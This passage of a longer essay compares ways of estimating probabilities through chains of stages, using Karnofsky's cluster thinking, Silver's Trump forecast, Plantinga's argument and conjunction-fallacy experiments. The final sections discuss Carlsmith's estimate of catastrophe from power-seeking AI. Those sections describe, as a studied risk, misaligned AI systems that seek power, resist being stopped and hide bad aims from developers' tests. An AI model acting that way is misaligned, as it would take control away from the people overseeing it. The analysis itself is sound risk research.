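| 1,000 | 1 | 500.5 |

A bigger claim has even less effect if its uncertainty grows in proportion. Making the calculation more reliable without changing the claim has a large effect.

The formula assumes that the models' errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, objected to its results when two confident models disagree. If one model gives 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10 and another gives 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100, the combined estimate is 1,089. Beckstead thought it should be much higher, because the second model all but rules out a value near 1,000. Karnofsky defended the result, arguing that the first model rules out a value near 10,000 even more firmly. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, thought that one of the models must be badly wrong in such a case, so the truth probably does not lie between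 them.

Beckstead suggested treating the models as rivals and giving each a probability of being right. If there is a 10% chance that a charity is worth 1,000 and a 90% chance that it is worth 1, its expected value is about 101. A large enough claim can then still dominate the decision, so whether any one model's influence is limited depends on how the models relate to each other. Karnofsky replied that in real decisions the models are usually overlapping ways of looking at one question, and that more than one can be useful. People who assess the risks of AI face the same difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues expect the field to use several models rather than one unified model, and they list how to combine them as an unsolved problem.

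### Why Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for decisions

One bad estimate can make the conclusion of a chain of assumptions badly wrong. Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Hanson listed ten conditions, including that civilisation survives, that the company keeps the body frozen and that scientists learn to model brain cells. He gave the one about modelling brain cells a 50% chance and the other nine 80% each, which makes revival about 6.7% likely. He calculated that even a 5% chance was worth $125,000 to someone earning $50,000 a year, roughly the highest price of cryonics at the time. But if one of the 80% estimates should really be 1 in 100,000, the chance of revival falls to less than one in a million. Leaving out a condition that unlikely would have a similar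 effect on the estimate.

A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, kept the ten conditions but changed the probabilities, and got about 1 in 7 million. At the other extreme, *Will Cryonics Work?* puts the chance of success at 85% or higher, but it assumes that the patient is preserved well, the future isn't dystopian and the necessary technology is developed. Those assumptions cover much of what Hanson was trying to estimate.

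Karnofsky thinks people are more likely to overlook conditions and overrate probabilities than the reverse, and that long chains of assumptions therefore tend to make unusual plans look too good. This is plausible for a plan that needs every step to work. But a chain can also leave out other ways to reach the same result, which makes a plan look worse than it is.

His second reason is that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and let none of them dominate. He cites the election forecaster Nate Silver, who worries when his forecasts differ greatly from his competitors'. If one part of such a system gave an answer ten billion times larger than the others, a programmer would suspect a coding error. The comparison supports combining models, but election forecasters can check their methods against results, while a donor to space research may never find out whether the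 estimate was right.

Karnofsky also expects most effects of a donation to be ones nobody has thought of. A model cannot include these, but he thinks general patterns can help predict them. For example, expert opinion often indicates which conclusion undiscovered arguments will support. In his experience, following ordinary moral rules also tends to have unexpected good effects, while breaking them for the sake of a distant goal tends to have bad ones.

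### What sequence thinking does better

Despite all this, Karnofsky believes the world needs an increase in sequence thinking more than an increase in cluster thinking. He thinks most people stay far too close to what is normal. Following a chain of reasoning while ignoring conventional wisdom can uncover ideas that conventional wisdom would have ruled out. He at first resisted several ideas that he later thought extremely important, including the value of letting workers move between countries and the danger of global catastrophes. They looked to him like naive chains of logic, but their supporters had researched them more thoroughly than he realised.

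Sequence thinking is also easier to check than cluster thinking, because a chain shows each assumption separately, while a cluster thinker may rely on dozens of half-remembered patterns that are hard to explain to anyone else. Hanson defends his breakdown of cryonics on these grounds, comparing it to asking people who sue for damages to itemise them. His disagreement with the reader who got 1 in 7 million supports this. Their totals differ by a factor of about 500,000, and the whole gap comes from four steps about modelling, preserving and scanning the brain. They could not have located the disagreement this way if they had only called cryonics "possible" and "absurd".

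Karnofsky adds that people who rely on sequence thinking often ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but end up understanding it more deeply than cluster thinkers, who tend to have reasonable opinions from the start and improve less with study. He therefore recommends sequence thinking for exploring a subject and cluster thinking for making the final choice.

He makes an exception for promising new ideas, which he thinks are worth some support even when they are probably flawed, if that support leads people to test and improve them. One of his examples was GiveWell, whose early estimates of the cost of saving a life were too optimistic, but donors who followed its recommendations helped it grow and develop better methods.

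Critics later pressed GiveWell to model uncertainty more explicitly because they worried about the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate is often one whose value has been overestimated. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky seemed to favour correcting for such errors but saw serious difficulties in doing so formally. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* says that GiveWell mostly deals with the problem by adjusting important inputs sceptically, and that it will check more routinely how sensitive its results are to them. The sequence thinker in the charity example also adjusts the inputs of a single model, so the two styles are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

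### When the unusual conclusion is right

Limiting how much an uncertain argument can count will sometimes suppress a correct one. Robert Wiblin, another commenter, imagined a donor who believes that nothing exists beyond the solar system. A charity promoting space colonisation already gets the maximum score for potential impact but loses on other grounds. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger than anyone thought. The charity's score cannot rise, so the donor's decision stays the same. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking is right more often than sequence thinking, but that its failures come when the most is at stake, so it could do worse on average.

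Beckstead similarly argued that a vague fear that an action could cause a nuclear meltdown ought to outweigh several confident but trivial points, such as the rudeness of refusing. Karnofsky replied that certainty only limits how much weight an argument can have. A moderately certain argument can matter a great deal if the stakes are high, while an extremely uncertain one can matter only a little. He also endorses a general rule of taking precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of, which supports work on global catastrophes even without precise estimates.

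He did not think Wiblin's donor was necessarily wrong to ignore the discovery, which increases the possible benefit of colonising space but doesn't make it clearer whether the charity can bring colonisation about. His remedy for an important but uncertain argument is to reduce the uncertainty, and he hoped some people would specialise in investigating such arguments. This works when the uncertainty comes from a lack of research, as it did with the ideas he had once resisted. It helps less when the missing evidence will arrive only after the decision, which is common with unprecedented disasters.

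### Arguing with a cluster thinker

Karnofsky may tell people who present a careful argument that he sees no problem with the reasoning but is not giving it much weight. He advises them to ask how uncertain the argument is and whether other arguments based on different models reach the same conclusion. Better evidence for one of the argument's estimates is useful even if both sides already accept it as the best guess, because it makes the argument more robust.

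Karnofsky's example is the claim that donations do more good in poor countries than in rich ones. The basic argument is that people there are much poorer and that help costs less. He took it more seriously after learning that people he respected agreed, that even sceptical estimates of the cost of saving a life were impressively low, and that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox. Each of these facts makes it less likely that the argument has an undiscovered flaw, though none answers a specific objection to it.

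Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, pointed out that a cluster thinker can look very much like someone who is rationalising, because both may respond to the defeat of one argument by producing another. Karnofsky admitted he often mistakes one for the other, and said he gives the person's view intermediate weight while he is unsure. Beckstead was just as worried about fooling himself. Someone who loses one of ten arguments can always fall back on the other nine, so he thought the loss should prompt a fresh look at the rest.

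One way to keep track of arguments is to write them down. *tlevin's Quick takes* (2023) describes using a spreadsheet to choose between a job, law school and finishing a master's degree, with each option scored on every argument. On the argument that further study delays a full-time career, the job scored 10, the master's 3 and law school 0. The spreadsheet showed when a new adviser was repeating an old argument, and it kept the latest conversation from seeming the most important. tlevin did not treat the totals as a final answer.

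### Is a partial win worth having?

In February 2025 tlevin, who worked on AI governance funding at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied Karnofsky's distinction between sequence thinking and cluster thinking to a disagreement in AI safety. People at an effective altruism conference had kept asking whether a particular policy or technical win would matter without some other, harder win. tlevin thought the harder win might well never come, but could describe situations in which the easier one would still matter a lot.

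Another commenter could not see why, since a sequence thinker can add to the model any story in which the easier win helps by itself. Suppose a new law would prevent a disaster if researchers also solved a hard technical problem, which has a 10% chance. A model with only this route gives the law a 10% chance of preventing the disaster. If the law also has a 20% chance of preventing it when the problem remains unsolved, the same model can include that route, and the total becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28%.

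Someone defending tlevin's point accepted this, but argued that sequence thinkers tend to use simple models with too few causal links, and so conclude too readily that one step is essential and another useless. The commenter replied that leaving out a link is a different mistake from relying on one model, and doubted that sequence thinkers make the first mistake more often than other people. Neither side had a record of past judgements to test this against.

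## Forecasting a nomination in six stages

Nate Silver, whom Karnofsky cites in support of combining several models, made one of his best-known forecasts with a single chain of assumptions. In August 2015, when Donald Trump led the polls for the Republican presidential nomination, Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom" on his website, FiveThirtyEight. To win the nomination, Trump would have to survive the crowded early months of the campaign, closer scrutiny once voters started paying attention, the first contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the long accumulation of delegates, and the party convention. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or about 2%.

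Morris (2016) recalled that Silver's team compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, who had surged and faded four years earlier. By early January the estimate was 12 or 13%, and in May Trump's last rivals dropped out. Silver then published a long account of what had gone wrong. A forum post, *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), quotes his view that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". A fairly small change to the chain produces such a figure, since 70% at each stage instead of 50% gives 12%.

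Yudkowsky had already criticised the forecast in March 2016, when Trump had passed the first four stages and betting markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. With two stages left at 50% each, Silver's method implied 25%. Yudkowsky allowed that a low starting probability might have been reasonable, but he thought the method was at fault. He called the error the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a writer splits an event into stages, gives each one a probability, and multiplies them until the event looks very unlikely. Critics have since made the same criticism of estimates of AI catastrophe.

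### Three ways to get too low a number

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people multiply unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones. He suspected that Silver had estimated Trump's chances in the spring from how strong he looked in August. But if Trump was still in the race by spring, he would have turned out to be much stronger than that.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that Republican voters really want Trump, in which case he has a 90% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise his support is shallow and he has a 40% chance of passing each stage. As of August, his chance of passing any given stage, considered on its own, is 50%, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that his support is real, which raises his chance of passing the next one.

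| Stage | Chance of passing, given that he passed the earlier ones | Chance of passing every stage so far | The same, using 50% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 13% |
| 4 | 77% | 15% | 6% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| 6 | 87% | 11% | 1.6% |

The right answer is 11%, about seven times the 1.6% that comes from treating the stages as independent. After four successes, the probability that the support is real has risen from 20% to 86%, and Trump has a 72% chance of passing the last two stages. These inputs are invented, but they show that someone could have given Trump a 50% chance at each stage and 11% overall in August, and still agreed with the markets in March.

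Even forecasters who know the rule may not apply it strongly enough. Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising victory than when they see one. An urn problem described by Tversky and Kahneman makes this plausible. Two thirds of the balls in the urn are one colour and one third another. Someone who draws four red balls and one white should think it 8 to 1 that the urn is mostly red, and someone who draws twelve red and eight white should think it 16 to 1. Most people find the first sample more convincing, and the odds they give in such problems are generally far too close to even. If people underreact to evidence they have been told about, they probably underreact to hypothetical election results too.

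The second mechanism is leaving out other routes to the nomination. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an early contest and, after winning it, a 60% chance of the nomination. Multiplying gives 30%. If a candidate who loses the early contest still has a 20% chance of the nomination, the correct chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 40%. Trump lost in Iowa before winning in New Hampshire. Yudkowsky did not think this mistake had mattered much in Silver's forecast, but he had often seen it elsewhere.

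Yudkowsky's third point was that people tend to choose moderate probabilities. To match the market's 74%, a forecaster had to give Trump about a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then about an 80% chance at the convention. Yudkowsky said these figures would have sounded overconfident without the market, especially to readers who had learned to distrust overconfidence. But a forecaster who avoids high probabilities can make any event look unlikely by adding stages, and someone who wants a low answer has a reason to add them.

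Some long chains of predictions are likely to be true as a whole. In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, Swinburne imagines taking 90 widgets at random from a batch of 100 and finding that they are all red. He puts the probability that the whole batch is red at about 90%. That conclusion depends on ten predictions, one for each remaining widget, so each must be about 99% likely. Someone who capped each prediction at 90% would give the whole chain a probability of at most about 35%.

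Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment that measured this kind of caution. One group considered 24 quantities, such as the flying distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each, they named a high value that they thought the true figure had only a 10% chance of exceeding, and a low value that they thought it had only a 10% chance of falling below. A second group saw the first group's typical answers and gave the odds on each. Their odds should have been about 9 to 1 (90%), but were typically 3 to 1 (75%). These odds were too cautious when checked against the true figures. A forecaster who gave 75% to six stages that each deserved 90% would get 18% for the whole chain instead of 53%.

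The first group made the opposite mistake, and the true figures fell outside their limits too often. People can therefore be too confident about a quantity when asked for a value but too cautious about it when asked for a probability, which is what a forecaster working in stages has to supply.

A forecaster who is underconfident about each stage can also end up overconfident about the outcome. Giving Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages looks modest, but it implies 98% confidence that he will lose.

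### The case for multiplying

The product rule is a theorem, so multiplying the conditional probabilities of the stages always gives the right probability that all the stages happen, as long as each conditional probability is right. Yudkowsky relied on it himself when he split the market's 74% into 90% and 80%. Several commenters on his post disliked his name for the fallacy because it leaves unclear whether the mistake is splitting a question into stages or making errors while doing so. They worried that a critic could dismiss an estimate just because it had stages.

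They were thinking of an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who, like Hanson, had broken down the chance that cryonics would work. Yudkowsky called it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote in the original had explained. For instance, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He had also thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a civilisation that could do it at all would probably have very cheap computers.

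Kaufman had considered other routes but left them out because he thought only scanning the frozen brain and running it on a computer had a serious chance. He put the chance of reviving the body itself below 0.1%, since the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He also denied looking for reasons to say no. Two friends had almost persuaded him to sign up, and he had decided how high the probability would need to be before he calculated it.

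He conceded part of the third criticism. His first version had so many categories for unspecified problems that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure, and he corrected this in a later version. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have all succeeded.

One commenter showed how hard it is to make each estimate conditional on the earlier ones. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that the company would freeze him properly and keep him frozen. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later problems less likely. To allow for this, Kaufman would have had to reconsider each of his roughly 30 estimates given all the previous ones. He may have intended every estimate to be conditional and still not have adjusted them enough.

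Kaufman's best evidence for the method came from business. Companies often estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the proportions who complete each step, such as viewing a product, adding it to the basket and paying. He said these estimates are imperfect but much better than guessing the total directly. However, a company can base its conditional probabilities on data, such as how many of the people who fill a basket go on to pay. There have been hardly any candidates like Trump, so nobody can measure how often they win a convention after surviving five earlier stages.

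A participant in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies, gave evidence from a more similar task. He recalled that the project's best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This suggests that skilled forecasters can use the method safely, but it doesn't prove that the method made them accurate. They may have been good at choosing the probabilities or have adjusted the answers afterwards.

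Trump's victory is only weak evidence against the method. Events with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty, and Silver has made many forecasts. Suppose one forecaster had given Trump 2% and another 12%, and each was equally likely to be right. Trump's nomination would raise the second forecaster's probability of being right from 50% to 86%, because that forecast made it six times as probable. But people discuss this forecast because it failed. A fair test would also include all the long-shot candidates who lost after someone calculated a low probability for them.

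The contrast between 74% and 25% is also less damaging than it looks. Silver's 25% was an average over all the ways Trump might have got through the first four stages, including narrow escapes. By March, traders knew he had done so with a commanding lead. Suppose his chance of getting through the remaining two stages would have been 74% after a strong run and 10% after a weak one. Then 25% was the right average if about a quarter of the possible ways through were strong runs. Yudkowsky's criticism assumes that a forecaster in August should have thought a strong run was the usual way for Trump to survive that long. That assumption is plausible, but the market price alone does not establish it.

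The political forecaster Sam Wang thought Silver's mistake had little to do with stages. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argues that clear signs had long pointed to Trump and that Silver had gone beyond the data. In *Did data journalism lose*, he says that observers could have recognised Trump as a serious contender sometime between July 2015, when he might have been a passing fashion, and January 2016. On this account, Silver first went wrong by choosing 50%, which gave a candidate little credit for leading the polls.

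### When the product is only a minimum

Alternative routes were central to Plantinga's objection to historical arguments for Christianity. In *Warranted Christian Belief*, he set out a chain of six claims: God exists, God would reveal something to humanity, Jesus's teachings can be extended to the main Christian doctrines, Jesus rose from the dead, God thereby endorsed his teachings, and the church he founded preserves them from error. Plantinga gave each claim a probability of about 0.8 or 0.9, which he considered generous, and the product was 0.35. *Rationality and public evidence* (Plantinga, 2001) concludes that such arguments do not even show that Christian belief is more probable than not.

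The formula he used does not support that conclusion by itself. Portugal (2012), in *Plantinga and the Bayesian Justification of Beliefs*, sets it out:

P(X given Y) ≥ P(X given Z and Y) × P(Z given Y)

The sign means "greater than or equal to". In Plantinga's illustration, there is a 90% chance that Paul is at a party and, if he is, a 90% chance that Eleonore is there. The product, 81%, is the probability that both are there. Eleonore might also come without Paul. If there is a 50% chance that she would, the probability that she is at the party is 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86%. If we don't know how likely she is to come without him, we can say only that the probability is between 81% and 91%.

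Swinburne complained that Plantinga acknowledged this point but did not pursue it. If the six claims together guarantee that the doctrines are true, the full probability of the doctrines is 0.35 plus 0.65 times the probability that they are true despite at least one claim being false. The total passes 50% once that second probability exceeds about 23%. However, some of the claims are necessary for all the doctrines to be true. The resurrection, for example, is itself one of the doctrines. Similarly, in Silver's chain, Trump could have stumbled at an early stage and recovered, but he could not become the nominee without winning at the convention.

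The philosophers Timothy and Lydia McGrew replied differently, in *On the historical argument* (2006) and elsewhere. In *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018), Lydia McGrew says that Plantinga confused a prior probability, held before seeing the evidence, with a posterior probability, held afterwards. He had treated the probability that God exists, judged on general background knowledge, as an upper limit on the probability of the resurrection. Such a limit holds when both probabilities are judged on the same evidence, since a resurrection by God requires God to exist. But good historical evidence for the resurrection raises both probabilities.

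McGrew gives the example of a person who has never heard of Croatia and receives an email from a Croatian who wants to discuss philosophy. Before the email, this person would have thought it improbable that such a country existed. Afterwards, it is very probable that both the country and this particular Croatian exist. The Croatian's existence is still no more probable than the country's, but it is far more probable than the country's was before the email.

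Silver's 2% was a probability based on the evidence available in August, so it did not limit what he should believe in March. Each stage Trump passed was new evidence about the remaining stages. McGrew's point does not justify the original forecast, though, because a forecaster has to work with the evidence available at the time.

Portugal tries to reverse Plantinga's result by treating the claims in the chain as evidence. He starts with a sceptic who gives Christian doctrine a probability of 10%. Learning that God exists raises this to 45%, learning that God would make a revelation raises it to 81%, and learning the claim about Jesus's teachings raises it to 91%. But the sceptic has not learned any of this, and God's existence is part of the dispute. Plantinga had warned against adding the intermediate claims to what is already known, as Portugal's calculation does. A claim can serve as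 evidence only to the extent that it has independent support.

The two sides agreed more by the end of the dispute. William Lane Craig, in an answer on Biola University's website, says that Plantinga accepted the McGrews' analysis and insisted that he had objected only to the way Swinburne first presented his argument. Swinburne replied that he had always meant to add the evidence in stages.

### Which way people err

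Yudkowsky's three mechanisms all make a chain look less probable than it is, but the best-known experiments found the opposite error. In the marble bets in Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people overestimated the probability of a run of seven draws because their estimates stayed too close to the probability of a single draw. Beyth-Marom's *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* later tested repeated and unique events, with and without causal links between them. People used different strategies in different situations but still overestimated the combined probability.

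An even more basic error is to think that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. This is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman found in many settings in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their most famous problem describes Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable.

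| Who answered | What they rated as more probable | Than what | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 students | Linda is a bank teller and an active feminist | Linda is a bank teller | 85% |
| 103 hospital doctors | A patient with a blood clot in the lungs has partial paralysis and shortness of breath | The patient has partial paralysis | 91% on average, over several such cases |
| 93 people who answered a newspaper advertisement | The tennis champion Björn Borg loses the first set of a final but wins the match | He loses the first set | 72% |

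Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how likely a description is by how well it fits what they know. Feminism fitted Linda and winning fitted Borg, so adding these details made the descriptions seem more likely. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly. The error rate fell to 56% when they asked people to bet on one of the two statements, and it was 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that the error is very rare for some pairs of events, so the 85% rate for Linda does not hold for all pairs.

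The experiment most relevant to political forecasting involved 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate, but it supplied a reason for the suspension and made the forecast seem more than three times as likely.

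Students made the same mistake when estimating the probability of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. They gave it 2.2%, but gave 3.1% to a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California. Tversky and Kahneman warned that a lawyer or political analyst can make a story more convincing by adding guesses about motives and causes, even though each addition can only lower the story's probability.

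The errors described so far favour the chain, but other experiments show that the result depends on which possibilities a list spells out. In 1978 Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of why a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starter, fuel, ignition, engine and vandalism, and a last one for all other problems. People assigned about 8% of failures to that last branch. Another group saw a version without the starter, ignition and vandalism branches, to which the first group had assigned a total of 39%. The second group should therefore have assigned 47% to the last branch, but they assigned only 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow enough for the missing branches.

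Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described a related effect, called unpacking, in 1994. They asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. When students gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the three averages added to 73%. Both questions cover the same deaths, but naming particular diseases brought more of those deaths to mind. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates found that people very commonly go further and rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone.

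Silver's "Six Stages of Doom" shows how unpacking can affect a forecast. The article described six ways for Trump to lose, each under its own heading, and gave less attention to ways he might win. A writer with the opposite aim could have told a detailed story in which a famous outsider splits the established candidates' vote and wins one state after another. Readers would probably have found Trump's victory more likely after the story than after the list.

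These results are compatible because people make different errors about chains at different points in the work, rather than having a single bias.

| What the forecaster does | Common error | Effect on the estimate for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the whole chain at a glance | Stays close to the probability of a single step | Too high |
| Judges a detailed story of success | Treats a good fit or a plausible cause as extra probability | Too high |
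| Lists the obstacles but misses some | Gives too little weight to whatever is not on the list | Too high |
| Lists many separate ways to fail | Gives them more weight in total than failure as a whole | Too low |
| Estimates each stage and multiplies | Chooses moderate figures and does not condition far enough | Too low |

In the marble bets, people knew that each draw had a 90% chance of success, but they made mistakes combining the seven draws in their heads. Multiplying on paper would have given them 48%. Silver multiplied correctly, but he had to guess the probability of each stage. Someone who multiplied correctly but guessed 75% for each of the seven draws would have put the chance of all seven succeeding at 13%. Writing the stages down therefore replaces a risk of overestimating with a risk of underestimating, and which risk is greater depends on how well the forecaster knows the stages.

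### Whether splitting a question up helps

Writing the parts down helps people combine them more accurately. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, found that people overestimated the combined probability less when they could see the probabilities of the separate events while judging it. Giving them more experience of the separate events did not eliminate the overestimation. These events had known frequencies, so the experiment provides little evidence about stages that nobody has observed before.

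In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong studied people who had to guess the parts as well. They gave 280 people ten problems about unfamiliar quantities, and compared direct guesses with answers made by multiplying guesses about the parts. Splitting the problem helped when the quantity was very large and people had little idea of its size, but it often made answers to other problems worse. In an earlier review of two published studies, they had found a similar pattern, with improvement on nine problems of the first kind and no advantage on six others.

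That evidence only partly carries over to probabilities. Someone who estimates the number of dentists in a country may guess too many people and too few visits per person, and the two errors will partly cancel. The same can happen with the stages of a forecast if the errors are unrelated. But if the forecaster is too cautious about every stage, or underestimates a fact that all the stages depend on, every error lowers the answer and each extra stage adds to the total error. Splitting a question is therefore most useful when the forecaster has separate evidence about each part, as with Kaufman's businesses. It adds little when all six guesses come from a single impression of the candidate.

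Applying the same method to the other possible outcomes can expose the error. Kaufman gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of war, and also a 50% chance of war with Russia and a 50% chance of war with China. Unless the two wars would always happen together, at least one of those figures is wrong.

A similar check works for the Republican contest, which had 17 prominent candidates in August 2015. If each had a 50% chance at each of six stages, their chances of winning the nomination would add up to 27%, although the party was almost certain to nominate one of them. An average candidate in a field of 17 has about a 6% chance, which requires a 62% chance at each stage. Silver's 50% gave Trump, the leader in the polls, about a quarter of an equal share, even though it looked neutral. Silver could have defended that by pointing to Cain and Bachmann, but he would also have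 had to divide the other 98% among 16 people who were all behind Trump in the polls.

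## A six-premise estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI

Almost six years after Silver's forecast, Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might seek power and resist attempts to stop it, because power helps with almost any goal.

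Carlsmith split the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last premise concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Chance that it and all earlier premises hold |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
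| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Damage: some systems in use seek power in ways that do great harm, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
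| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the result most, since they multiply to 16% and the other four multiply to 32%. On alignment difficulty, Carlsmith expected a perfectly safe system to be very hard to build, because developers select systems for behaviour they can measure and do not directly control the systems' aims. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. Companies would also have reasons to avoid using a system they distrusted, and he was unsure how often a system would hide bad aims well enough to pass their tests.

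On disempowerment, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, is very far from the defeat of all humanity. Disasters of that size might lead governments to recall products, ban some systems and sign treaties. But he also thought the world might well fail to respond in time, especially if AI was improving very quickly.

### How firmly Carlsmith held the 5%

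Carlsmith described his figures as unstable. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The product was also a minimum, because catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

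By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He did not publish new figures for the premises, but fairly small changes would double the product. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% and leaving the last unchanged gives 10%.

Companies now openly try to build AI systems that plan and act by themselves, so the first two premises look more likely than they did in 2021. If both were certain, the estimate would be 9.9%, the product of Carlsmith's other four figures. But those four would probably change too. One of his reasons for hope about alignment was that researchers might have 50 years to work on it, and they will have much less time if the systems arrive soon.

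The exact wording of a premise also matters. One critic later described the 80% for incentives as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents, which made the figure look absurd. Commenters objected that the premise was about strong incentives to build systems with all three of Carlsmith's properties, and the critic accepted the correction. One of these commenters still preferred 90% or 95%, and thought AI could take over even without such incentives.

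Carlsmith moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the typical person there. Some of his new colleagues were also very worried. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger's estimate covers a much shorter period than Carlsmith's and a narrower kind of disaster.

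### Comparing the reviewers' products with their overall estimates

If splitting an argument into stages makes people's answers too low, their overall estimates should be higher than the product of their probabilities for each stage. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of the report, and twelve let it publish their probabilities in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nine of the twelve gave a figure for every premise.

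| Reviewer | Product of the six premises | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 11% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Eight of the nine overall estimates are the same as the product or very close to it. This is weak evidence that the method works, because most of these reviewers probably got their overall estimate by multiplying, which produces a match even if the probability given to every premise is too low. A better test would be to ask people for the overall probability before showing them the premises.

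Kokotajlo is the exception. His 65% could include catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, but these are unlikely to explain the whole 21-point gap between that figure and the product of his premise probabilities. Carlsmith thought that almost any catastrophe of this kind would satisfy the last three premises, which leaves cases where the systems are possible but the incentives are weak or alignment is not especially hard. Those cases have a probability of 25% on Kokotajlo's figures, and catastrophe would have to follow in about 86% of them to close the gap. He more likely distrusted the product, since the multiple-stage fallacy was one of his objections to the report.

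Nate Soares had the same worry and grouped the premises differently. He gave 85% to timelines, 95% to alignment difficulty and 95% to everything after that. These multiply to 77%, and he put the overall risk higher. His last figure covers three of Carlsmith's premises, so someone who estimated those three separately would have to give each about 98% to agree with him. Soares also thought the report should have asked what has to go right for humanity to survive, and Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

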